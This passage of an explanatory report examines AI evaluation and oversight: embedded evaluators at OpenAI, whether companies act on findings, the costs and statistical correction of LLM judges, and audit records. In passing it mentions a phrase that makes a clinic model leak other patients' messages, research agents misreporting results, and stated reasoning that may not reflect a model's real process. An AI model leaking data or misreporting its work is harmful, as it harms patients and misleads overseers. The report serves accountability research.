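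OpenAI has accepted some limits on this power. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Readers can at least learn from such disclosures that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds.

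Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, although its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the September letter asking for that level of access. He may reasonably have thought that a limited pilot was better than none, especially as the two organisations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. But the planned follow-up gives Transluce something to lose if the first report angers OpenAI, even though neither organisation pays the other.

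Critics focus on whom the evaluators can talk to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argues that employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which might well deter an employee with a serious concern.

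OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours but gives it some control over whether some of the most useful evidence is published. In the clinic example, an auditor who couldn't independently verify a nurse's account of how staff stopped the clock would need the managers to confirm it before publishing it.

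In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and the questions they will study, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the main readers of Goodfire's work are the researchers whose models it will examine. The work isn't an audit, though it may make the models safer.

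Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedded evaluation a good first step, but one that may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. On the four-level assurance scale, the OpenAI pilots fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo had four months and access to training data, which goes beyond ordinary testing of a finished model. But each pilot covers a few questions that OpenAI agreed to, so even four favourable reports wouldn't amount to a favourable audit of the company.

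SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a wider promise in December, after signing an accord with the White House in September that contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

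The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company would satisfy its pledge by signing a contract by December 31, no matter how much time the auditor gets or whether it can examine the company's records or only test a chatbot. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor would check. The auditor could use outside criteria in the meantime or help write better ones, but an auditor who writes the standards shouldn't also judge whether they are adequate.

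### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that these evaluations matter. It collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

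Among these, the researchers identified only 211 adverse findings about a named model or developer that might indicate a real hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

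The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, because the study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the warning. Suppose a researcher tells the clinic that a certain phrase makes its model reveal other patients' messages. The clinic fixes the fault that night but tells nobody, because other clinics use the same software and are still vulnerable. The study would not count this fix as a response.

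A company might also have found and fixed the same fault itself without crediting anyone, or replaced the model before the report came out. It might have good reason to think the finding was mistaken. The 25 documented responses therefore mean that companies acted on at least 14% of significant findings, and the true share could be far higher. A documented response doesn't prove that the problem was solved unless someone repeats the test afterwards.

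The study gives much better support for a complaint about the system, which is that people outside the company can't tell whether anyone fixed the problem for most significant findings. It compares this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Even requiring companies to answer each significant finding within a fixed time, if only to disagree, would make silence more informative.

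Publicity can have an effect without such a rule. NPR reports that a recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development caused concern in the field and led some people to call for new regulation.

Many of the people who want stronger audits have worked together, so the Belfer study, the paper on assurance levels and the September letter aren't three independent opinions. Stephen Casper, the study's first listed author, contributed to the paper and signed the letter, as did Miles Brundage. Several of the paper's other contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would benefit if companies had to buy more of them. The arguments for stronger audits may still be right, and the results from Gujarat support them.

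### Would two auditors reach the same conclusion?

Researchers have measured how often two human reviewers, two LLM judges or two conference committees agree with each other. Nobody appears to have given two independent audit teams the same AI system, criteria and access and compared their opinions, so a clean opinion may depend on which firm the company hired.

In the nearest comparisons, separate checks of the same subjects disagreed widely. Two public bodies in New York looked at the same 32 companies, and one found one problem while the other found 17. In Gujarat, two teams measured the same chimneys within days of each other and got very different results. Bad incentives explain much of the gap in Gujarat, so these cases don't show how far two honest and careful auditors would differ.

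OpenAI's four assessors won't provide the missing figure, because each is studying a different question with different access. Apollo and METR both plan to look for misbehaviour during training, so their reports may overlap enough for a rough comparison. It would help if evaluators published their disagreements, as requested in the September letter.

A proper test would also show how much both auditors had missed. Suppose two teams audit the clinic separately. The first finds 10 faults and the second finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team caught 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all faults, there are about 20 in total, since 8 is 40% of 20. Together the teams found 14 different faults, so both teams missed about 6.

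This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the same kinds of fault, perhaps because they trained at the same firm or use the same AI model to search the logs, the real number of missed faults is higher. Two full audits of an AI developer would be expensive, but two teams could be given the same documents in a cheaper trial and their opinions compared. That would test their judgement, though not their ability to find documents the company hadn't offered.

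## What does each kind of evaluation cost, and can a cheap one be corrected?

An LLM judge can compare two pieces of professional work for about five cents, while an expert's comparison can cost more than $69 in wages. The judge's average score may be wrong, but a random sample of human verdicts can correct it. The correction is reliable, although it usually reduces the number of human reviews needed by less than half.

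### Set-up costs and running costs

Evaluating n outputs costs F + c × n, where F is the setup cost and c is the cost per output. c is high for human review and very low for an LLM judge, but the judge's setup cost includes writing the rubric and paying experts to label the answers used to test it.

Suppose a clinician costs the clinic $60 an hour and takes six minutes to read each answer. Each answer would then cost $6 to check, and all 10,000 would cost $60,000 a month. A judge that reads 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, at $2.50 per million tokens, would cost $50 a month for the same answers. If the judge cost $5,000 to set up and its verdicts could replace the clinician's, it would become cheaper after about 830 answers. The clinic would also have to repeat part of the testing whenever it changed the judge, the rubric or the model that writes the answers.

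Human review also has set-up costs that recur. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested AI models on executives' decisions, notes that an organisation eventually loses access to the experts who took part. A new group would score somewhat differently, so a fair comparison with a newer model could mean repeating the whole study.

### What does one verdict cost?

In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so evaluating one model took more than a working year of one person's time. The nine comparisons for a typical task together took longer than the seven hours a professional needed to do it.

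Patwardhan and colleagues say the graders were well paid but don't give a figure. A rough substitute is the average pay of US academics who review papers, which *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) puts at $69.25 an hour. At that rate, grading one model would cost at least $137,000, and grading all seven in the study about $960,000.

An LLM judge that read 20,000 tokens per comparison would read 39.6 million tokens for one model. That would cost $99 at $2.50 per million tokens, the April 2026 price that Norman and colleagues list for GPT-5.4. Prices for the 21 judges they tested ranged from $0.15 to $5.00 per million, so the total would be between $6 and $198. The actual cost could be several times higher if the judge reasons at length or opens large files, but even $1,000 would be less than 1% of the experts' wages.

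AI judges were already cheap in 2023, when *JudgeLM* reported spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 verdicts, or four cents each. Human ratings can be cheap too. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026), Hamna, Bhat and colleagues paid Indian data workers 20 rupees, about 23 US cents, for each health chatbot reply they rated. These workers knew the local languages and how people around them use chatbots, but they weren't clinicians. The project also required interviews with five civil-society organisations before the rating began.

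Journals rarely pay for peer review, so its cost is easy to miss. Aczel and colleagues estimate that each review takes six hours, based on surveys of reviewers' self-reported time. At US pay, that is about $415. They put the worldwide total for 2020 at 131 million hours. Universities and the reviewers themselves mostly paid for that time.

AI reviews cost far less than human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. At least two people also reviewed every paper. If each reviewer spent six hours per paper, their time was worth about $19 million at US pay, compared with less than $23,000 for the AI reviews. The AI figure covers only the use of the model, not the work of building the system and inspecting an early batch of its output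 by hand.

The AAAI pilot didn't save reviewers any time, because it added AI reviews to the human ones. Among committee members who answered a survey, 47% said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to find, and 49% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to answer, so these opinions may not be typical, but they give little support for dropping the human reviews.

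Audits are the hardest to price. There seems to be no public list of fees for auditing AI companies, and the Gujarat experiment's fees were for measuring factory pollution. Staff wages give a rough idea of the cost. Apollo Research planned to assign six people to OpenAI for four months. At $69.25 an hour, their wages would come to about $245,000, and specialists in AI safety may well earn more.

| Evaluation | Approximate cost | What the figure leaves out |
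|---|---|---|
| One expert comparison in GDPval | Over $69 | Recruiting, testing and training the experts |
| One LLM comparison of the same work | $0.05 | Building and testing the judge; long reasoning |
| One chatbot reply rated by an Indian data worker | $0.23 | Interviews and task design |
| One human review of a paper | $415 | Editors' time |
| One AI review at AAAI-26 | Under $1 | Building the system and checking its output |
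| One four-month assessment by six people | $245,000 | Overheads, computing and the company's own staff time |

These units are not interchangeable, because the assessment at OpenAI could find a problem in the company's training records that no number of five-cent verdicts on finished answers would reveal.

### Correcting a judge with human verdicts

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap verdicts with a small number of trusted ones. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for scientists who use machine-learning predictions in place of expensive measurements. It uses the trusted verdicts to estimate the average error of the cheap ones, then subtracts that error from the overall result.

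Suppose the clinic's judge passes 80% of the month's 10,000 answers. Clinicians read a random sample of 400 of these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Clinicians pass | Clinicians fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 272 | 44 | 316 (79%) |
| Judge fails | 8 | 76 | 84 (21%) |
| Total | 280 (70%) | 120 (30%) | 400 |

On these 400 answers, the judge's pass rate is 9 percentage points too high. The corrected rate for the month is therefore 80 − 9 = 71%.

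The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, depends mainly on how often the judge and clinicians disagree. Score each answer +1 if only the judge passes it, −1 if only the clinicians do, and 0 if they agree. The average is 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.09, and the variance is 0.13 − 0.09² = 0.122. The standard error of the corrected rate is

√(0.122/400 + 0.80 × 0.20/10,000) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

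Without the judge, the estimate would be 70%, with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. Adding the judge narrows the 95% interval from about 65.5–74.5% to 67.5–74.5%. The clinicians would have to read about 655 answers to get the same precision without it. The judge saves 255 readings, worth about $1,500 a month, so a set-up cost of $5,000 would take more than three months to recover.

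Running the judge on more answers would hardly help. Even with a million judge verdicts, the standard error would stay above 1.7 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 human reviews.

Simple subtraction can also make the estimate worse if the judge is poor, since it adds the judge's random mistakes to the calculation. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight, which falls towards zero as its verdicts become less informative. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human reviews the combined data are worth:

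effective number = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human reviews, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For the clinic, ρ² is 0.46, so combining the 400 human reviews with the judge's verdicts gives about the same precision as 720 human reviews alone. The best weight is about 0.74, which gives an estimated pass rate of 70.7% with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

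Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The clinic's judge only just meets the recommendation. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human verdicts for each system or condition, but with only 30, the clinic's estimate would have a margin of error of more than 12 points in either direction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their intervals contain the true value as often as promised, however bad the predictions are. When they tested the method on real data, the reduction in measurements needed varied a lot. Establishing a result about proteins took 316 measurements with predictions and 799 without. The numbers were 189 and 449 for the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms, and 764 and 900 for gene activity. In every test, treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that missed the true value.

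The guarantee holds only if the sample is random. If the clinicians choose which answers to read, or the clinic picks the ones that are easiest to find, the judge's error on those answers may differ from its error on the rest. The guarantee also fails if the clinic uses the same 400 answers to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then do unusually well on them and the correction would be too small.

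The method also treats the human verdicts as correct, so any mistake the clinicians share stays in the corrected rate. Arawjo advises against mixing people and judges when people don't agree well with one another. The psychiatrists who scored mental health replies would be a poor standard for correcting a judge.

### Is high agreement enough without a correction?

The clinic's judge agrees with the clinicians on 87% of answers, and its Cohen's kappa is 0.66, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. Yet its pass rate is 9 points too high, because it wrongly passes 44 answers and wrongly fails only 8, so most of the mistakes don't cancel out. The agreement rate doesn't reveal this because it counts both kinds of mistake the same way.

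*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 87% agreement can score a model up to 13 points too high or too low. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it could reverse a true difference of almost 26 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each model to guarantee the right ranking.

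Arawjo simulated running ordinary significance tests on uncorrected judge scores. These tests should falsely report a difference about 5% of the time. With pass/fail verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, a biased judge produced false findings about 37% of the time. For numerical scores, the risk was often greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small, steady bias looks like a real effect when the judge makes little random error. The simulations show that high agreement doesn't prevent false findings, but they don't measure how often real studies produce them, because the judges were biased by design.

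The clinic therefore needs a fresh human sample for each model it wants to compare. A correction of 9 points for the current model may be wrong for a new one that writes longer or more confident answers.

### What if the human sample isn't random?

The clinic may already have 400 human reviews of answers that patients complained about. Using them would save money, but bad answers are much more common among complaints. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that allows for this. It dates from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

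true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good answers the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of bad answers it fails. In the random sample, these are 272/280 = 97.1% and 76/120 = 63.3%. The formula gives (0.80 + 0.633 − 1) / (0.633 + 0.971 − 1), or about 72%.

If half of the complaint answers are bad and the judge has the same two error rates on them, it would pass about 67% of them, while clinicians would pass 50%. Subtracting this 17-point gap from 80% would give 63%, which is far too low. The formula would still give 72%, because it doesn't depend on how many of the reviewed answers were good.

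The formula is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. That is doubtful here, since patients may complain most about answers whose faults are subtle. The formula is also less precise. With the clinic's random sample, its standard error is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the standard error from the 400 human reviews alone. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when the clinic can draw a random sample.

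### Why a judge can rarely save more than half the work

Judges are often about as capable as the models they evaluate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limits how many human verdicts a judge can save. If the judge agrees with the correct verdict at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model's true pass rate, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. The result applies to pass/fail verdicts on randomly chosen outputs, and it holds however many outputs the judge reads.

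Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The judge makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. In the most helpful case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 100 right answers that it also rejects. Every answer it passes is then right, but so are half of the 200 it rejects.

Human reviewers now only need to estimate what share of the rejected answers is bad. The remaining variance is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 per answer, compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 without the judge, so the clinic would need 0.05/0.09 = 56% as many human reviews. As the model and the judge both approach 100% accuracy, this share falls towards 50% but never below it.

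Most judges use their mistakes less helpfully. One that passed everything would have the same 90% agreement but save no work.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked LLM judges to rate answers already known to be correct. The judges gave high ratings to 73.3% of them without the answer key and 97.5% with it. Similarly, a judge with a reliable drug database could check doses much better than the model recalls them. The limit also doesn't apply when a strong judge scores a weak model.

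The limit doesn't apply to the clinic's judge either, because its 87% agreement is higher than the model's 70% pass rate. A more general version of the theorem caps the saving at a factor of 2/e, where e is the judge's number of mistakes divided by the model's. For the clinic, e is 13/30, so the human reviews could in principle be worth up to 4.6 times as many, but they are actually worth only 1.8 times as many.

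Dorner and colleagues found the same in practice. On two standard tests, the judges' potential savings were nearly always less than a factor of two, and often much less, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. The clear exception came when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped a little. The models tested are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the generation of model, and developers still have to evaluate new models with judges that are no better.

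Choosing a cheaper LLM judge saves very little compared with the $2,400 the clinic would pay clinicians. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a cheap judge for its preference for one position when picking the best of a set of candidates. With a fixed budget, the correction raised the share of the best candidates it identified from 50% to 61%, and also choosing the most useful pairs to compare raised it to 82%. An expensive judge identified all of them for about 42 cents, so the clinic might as well use that one.

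### Which answers should people read?

The clinic can learn from a corrected pass rate how many answers are bad, but most of the bad ones still reach patients. To stop them, people have to read them before patients do. The table compares several designs for choosing which answers people read, at $6 per reading.

| Design | Human readings a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, used to correct the judge | 400 | $2,400 |
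| All answers that the judge passes but is unsure about | 1,000 | $6,000 |
| Random sample of answers that the judge confidently passes | 200 | $1,200 |
| Two reviewers for each of 400 answers, and a third if they disagree | About 900 | $5,400 |
| Random rechecks of reviewers' verdicts | 50 | $300 |

The clinic could use the judge for triage, which means sending doubtful cases to people. It could measure doubt by the probability the judge assigns to "pass", or by whether the verdict changes when the judge runs again. Triage works only for errors that show up as doubt.

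If the pattern in the clinic's sample holds for the whole month, the judge passes about 1,100 bad answers. Suppose it is unsure about 1,000 of its 8,000 passes, and clinicians review those and find 300 bad answers. The other 800 are among the 7,000 confident passes, which nobody reads. The flaw that makes a judge wrong can also make it confident. For example, a judge that learned an outdated dose can confidently pass an answer that repeats it.

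Reading the doubtful cases more carefully wouldn't reveal these errors. The clinic might conclude that it had only 300 bad answers and had caught them all. Leaving the doubtful cases out of the score would also be misleading. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge that abstains when unsure can bias an evaluation if it abstains more often on particularly good or bad answers.

The clinic can estimate how many bad answers the judge missed by having clinicians read a random sample of its confident passes. If they read 200 of the 7,000, they should find about 23 bad answers. Each answer in the sample represents 35, so the clinic would estimate that the judge had passed about 800 bad answers, with a likely range of 500 to 1,100. The review would catch only the 23, but those could show what kinds of error the judge misses. If ten of them contained the same outdated dose, a simple search could find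 the other answers with that dose.

Having two reviewers judge each answer and a third settle disagreements improves the human verdicts. For pass/fail verdicts, this gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third reviewer can't outvote two who agree, and it costs less. The physicians in JHealthBench-L disagreed on 24.4% of items. At that rate, each answer needs an average of 2.24 readings instead of 3.

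If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this design reduces the error rate to 2.8%. Both reviewers are wrong on 1% of answers, and they disagree on another 18%, of which the third reviewer gets 10% wrong. Shared mistakes would make the real rate higher, because the third reviewer isn't called in when the first two miss the same warning. The clinic could use the judge as one of the two reviewers, which would require only about 1.13 human readings per answer. This would catch some of the clinician's mistakes, but not the errors that both miss.

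Random rechecks test whether reviewers are doing their work. An auditor randomly picks some of a reviewer's past verdicts from the full record, and a second clinician reads those answers without seeing the original verdict. If 10% of the reviewer's verdicts are wrong, 20 rechecks have about a 12% chance of including none of the wrong ones, and 50 rechecks have less than a 1% chance. Rechecks can also make reviewers more careful if they can't predict which verdicts the auditor will choose. In Gujarat, rechecks of 20% of visits were part of the reform that made auditors more accurate.

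Auditors also need checking. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Repeating a whole audit would be expensive, but the body could ask to see the evidence for a few findings chosen at random.

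## What records make an evaluation accountable?

An evaluation is accountable when an outsider can find out who or what gave the verdict, what they saw, and why they reached it. The outsider must also be able to repeat or contest the verdict and trace what anyone did in response. Published AI evaluations usually leave out some of this information, and the European Union's record-keeping duties for high-risk AI systems don't start until December 2027.

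Suppose a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks a clinic's AI model whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The model replies that a few days at the lowest dose, with food, is fine. This advice is dangerous because taking the two medicines together raises the risk of serious bleeding. If the clinic's database records only "pass" for this reply, nobody can tell whether a reviewer was careless, the rubric was faulty or the clinic never checked the reply.

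A fuller record can show that the obvious explanation for a failure is wrong. In a public test of AI research agents, only 21 of 135 papers passed an integrity check by an LLM judge. The test's organisers also released the agents' files, so Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, could check 256 of the reported numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run, whereas commentators had tended to assume that the agents had invented their results.

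The files were useful only because someone traced each number to the run it was supposed to describe. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program to do the tracing. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications, but it certified only 23% of the numbers they had labelled. People could trace more than half of the rest, so a gap in the record is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misconduct.

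### Human review

For human review, the clinic should keep each reviewer's relevant qualifications, the instructions and rubric in force that day, and exactly what the reviewer saw. It should also keep every rating from before anyone discussed or averaged it, with a short reason. The record for answer 4,817 might read:

One record covers answer 4,817, from the monthly sample of 20 October, which reviewers graded using version 3 of the rubric. They saw the full question and reply but not the patient's notes. At 10:04, Nurse H-12, who had six years' experience in general practice, passed the answer with the comment "Low dose, short course, with food." At 10:31, Doctor H-03, a haematologist, failed it because it "ignores the bleeding risk with apixaban." Pharmacist H-07, the third reviewer, failed it for the same reason at 11:15, and the final verdict was a fail. Doctor H-03 phoned the patient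 at 11:40.

If the clinic kept only the final verdict, it would lose the nurse's line, which is the most useful one because it shows that the clinic should recheck other answers about blood thinners that the same nurse passed. The note on what reviewers saw also protects the nurse from unfair blame. If the patient had mentioned apixaban only in an earlier message that the nurse wasn't shown, the nurse could not have known about it.

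Reviewers should be able to correct a mistake but not overwrite the original entry. Otherwise the nurse, or a manager, could change "pass" to "fail" after the patient complains. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing public database of AI test results in which nobody can alter a record once it has been accepted. Contributors can only add a correction or retract the record.

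### Automated scoring

An LLM judge's verdict depends on its exact version, its prompt and its settings, as well as the code that turns its reply into a score. The clinic therefore needs all of these, along with the judge's raw output:

For example, the record of an automated evaluation might show that a model judged answer 4,817 at 09:11 on 14 October. It would give the model's name and dated version, and show that the model ran once at temperature 0 with prompt version 7 and rubric version 3. It would include the full question and reply, as well as the judge's raw output: "The reply gives the lowest dose and advises food. All criteria met." It would also list the result, a pass with probability 0.93, and the scoring code version, 2.4. Finally, it would show that the head of quality approved this set-up on 1 September and that the server sent the reply at 09:12.

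Anyone who reads this record beside the rubric can see that version 3 has no criterion about drug interactions, so the judge followed its instructions and still passed a dangerous answer. The clinic can add the criterion, rerun the judge on all of October's answers and look for other patients who received similar advice.

Two scores can be impossible to compare if the records don't name the software that ran the test. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an older language model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test. The scores differed because different programs ran the test. A reader who saw only the scores might have suspected an error or a dishonest report.

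Even with a complete record, a verdict may not be repeatable, because companies retire their models. If the patient complains two years later, the judge from October may no longer exist. The clinic could still show what the judge received and wrote, which is enough to contest the verdict, but running a newer judge would be a new evaluation. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the agents' papers to a second judge, a model from another company, with the same prompt, rubric and grading code, it passed twice as many as the first judge had.

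The clinic can reduce this problem by using a judge whose weights it can download and store. It should also store the software that runs the model, since the same weights can give different results under different software. If it prefers a commercial judge, it should run the old and new judges on the same few hundred answers before the old one is retired. This will show whether the new judge is stricter, but not how the old one would have rated a particular new answer.

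### Peer review

The record of a peer review should contain the version the reviewers read, their reports, the authors' replies, any conflicts of interest and the editor's reasons for the decision. Suppose the clinic submits a paper on its 200-answer sample and prints answer 4,817 in an appendix:

In the review record for Manuscript 118, Reviewer 2, a clinical pharmacologist who declared no conflicts, wrote on 3 March that the first version counted item 14 as a good answer although it was dangerous for a patient on apixaban. The authors replied on 20 March that they had copied the first reviewer's rating of that answer instead of the final verdict, and they corrected the pass rate from 92% to 91.5%. The editor accepted the paper on 2 April, noting that the correction did not affect the conclusion.

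This exchange shows a weakness in the editor's decision. If the authors copied one answer's rating wrongly, they may have copied others wrongly too, and nobody asked them to check. Someone who read only the published paper would have no reason to doubt the corrected figure of 91.5%.

Public submissions, as at STOC, let outsiders read what the reviewers read. Published reviews, as at ICLR, also give the reviewers' reasons. Neither necessarily shows how an editor or area chair weighed conflicting reviews, so editors and area chairs should record their reasons too.

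### Audits

An audit record starts with the claim and the scope. It then lists the access the auditor received and any the organisation refused. The working papers, which are the auditor's notes and evidence, connect each finding to its source. Suppose the clinic claims that a clinician reads every answer about blood thinners before the patient receives it:

The audit covered all branches from 1 to 31 October. The auditor had access to server logs and staff interviews, but the clinic refused access to internal messages. Working paper 31 shows that the server sent answer 4,817 at 09:12 on 14 October and that a clinician first opened it at 10:02 on 20 October. Of the 60 answers sampled, 9 went out unread. The adverse opinion, dated 15 December, carries the lead auditor's name and signature. The auditor will test a new sample in March.

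The human reviewers found that the answer was wrong, and the auditor found that the safeguard meant to stop it didn't work, a finding that didn't require judging the medical advice.

Financial auditors have much stricter rules about such files. In the United States, the file for a public company's audit must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. It must also show who did the work and who reviewed it. The firm must keep the file for seven years. Once it is complete, staff may add to it but not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. Congress strengthened the law in 2002, after employees of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers from their audits of the energy company Enron. AI auditors seem to have no comparable general rule for their working papers.

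AI companies have real secrets to protect, so the public will often receive a shorter version of an audit report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while publishing a summary or redacted version. They also want every report to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

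A redacted report should state what kind of information is missing, who asked for its removal and whether it affects the conclusion. A regulator with the full version could check that last point.

### The same score for different reasons

Suppose two reviewers both fail answer 4,817, one because of the bleeding risk and the other because the reply sounds curt. Their verdicts agree, but if the clinic acts on the second reason, it will soften the tone and leave the dangerous advice in place.

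In *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two human experts and two LLM evaluators rated 71 short cybersecurity explanations with the same rubric and justified their ratings in writing. The experts' justifications varied more in meaning than the LLMs' did, even when the experts had given the same rating.

The study is exploratory and includes only two experts, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also measures how similar the texts are, which isn't quite the same as measuring the similarity of the reasons. Experts may describe the same flaw in different words, and LLMs may use the same stock phrases for different flaws. Still, the study is a good argument for keeping written reasons beside the scores, because the scores alone would have hidden the variation.

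Reasons from an LLM judge need more caution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. The clinic can still check the claims in the explanation. If the judge writes that a reply warns about bleeding, anyone can read the reply to see whether it does. But the clinic can't assume that the judge would have failed the reply if the warning had been missing.

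### What do the standard reporting formats leave out?

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting AI evaluations. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of one model's test results. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online system that combines results from many sources. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for recording the circumstances of an audit.

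| Format | What it records | What it leaves out or makes optional |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Each score with its test, metric and prompting method; outside risk assessments; how to challenge a claim | Agreement between raters |
| Every Eval Ever | Who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the settings and what each score means | Individual outputs are optional, and few fields are compulsory |
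| Evaluation Cards | Results from Every Eval Ever, joined to descriptions of the tests and models, with warnings about missing information | Decisions from before or during the test, such as pilot runs, which belong in linked documents |
| Audit Cards | Who the auditors are, what they tested and how, their access, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work | Full details of each testing method, which the template leaves to other guidance |

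Caban noticed the missing field in EvalCards and proposes adding one for agreement between raters.

An empty field can also be hard to interpret. Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese language model, from published information. It lists 63 languages and 11 capability tests, but every entry under safety and outside risk assessment is "N.A." A reader can't tell whether nobody tested the model's safety or somebody did but never published the results. The card would be more useful with separate entries for "not tested", "not published" and "not applicable".

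Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. This is a strict measure, since a single missing setting is enough. But when they compared reports from developers and outsiders on the same tests, the developers had supplied none of the settings and the outsiders only 16.6%. Developers may well have these settings in their own files, but other people can't use them to reproduce the results unless they are published.

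Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs, which leaves nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The missing settings would often be the first place to look for an explanation.

Reports on audits and safety tests have had a different weakness, which is that they say little about the terms on which evaluators worked. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much context they gave, from 0 for none to 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what was tested, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. All seven reports from outside evaluators scored zero on selection and payment.

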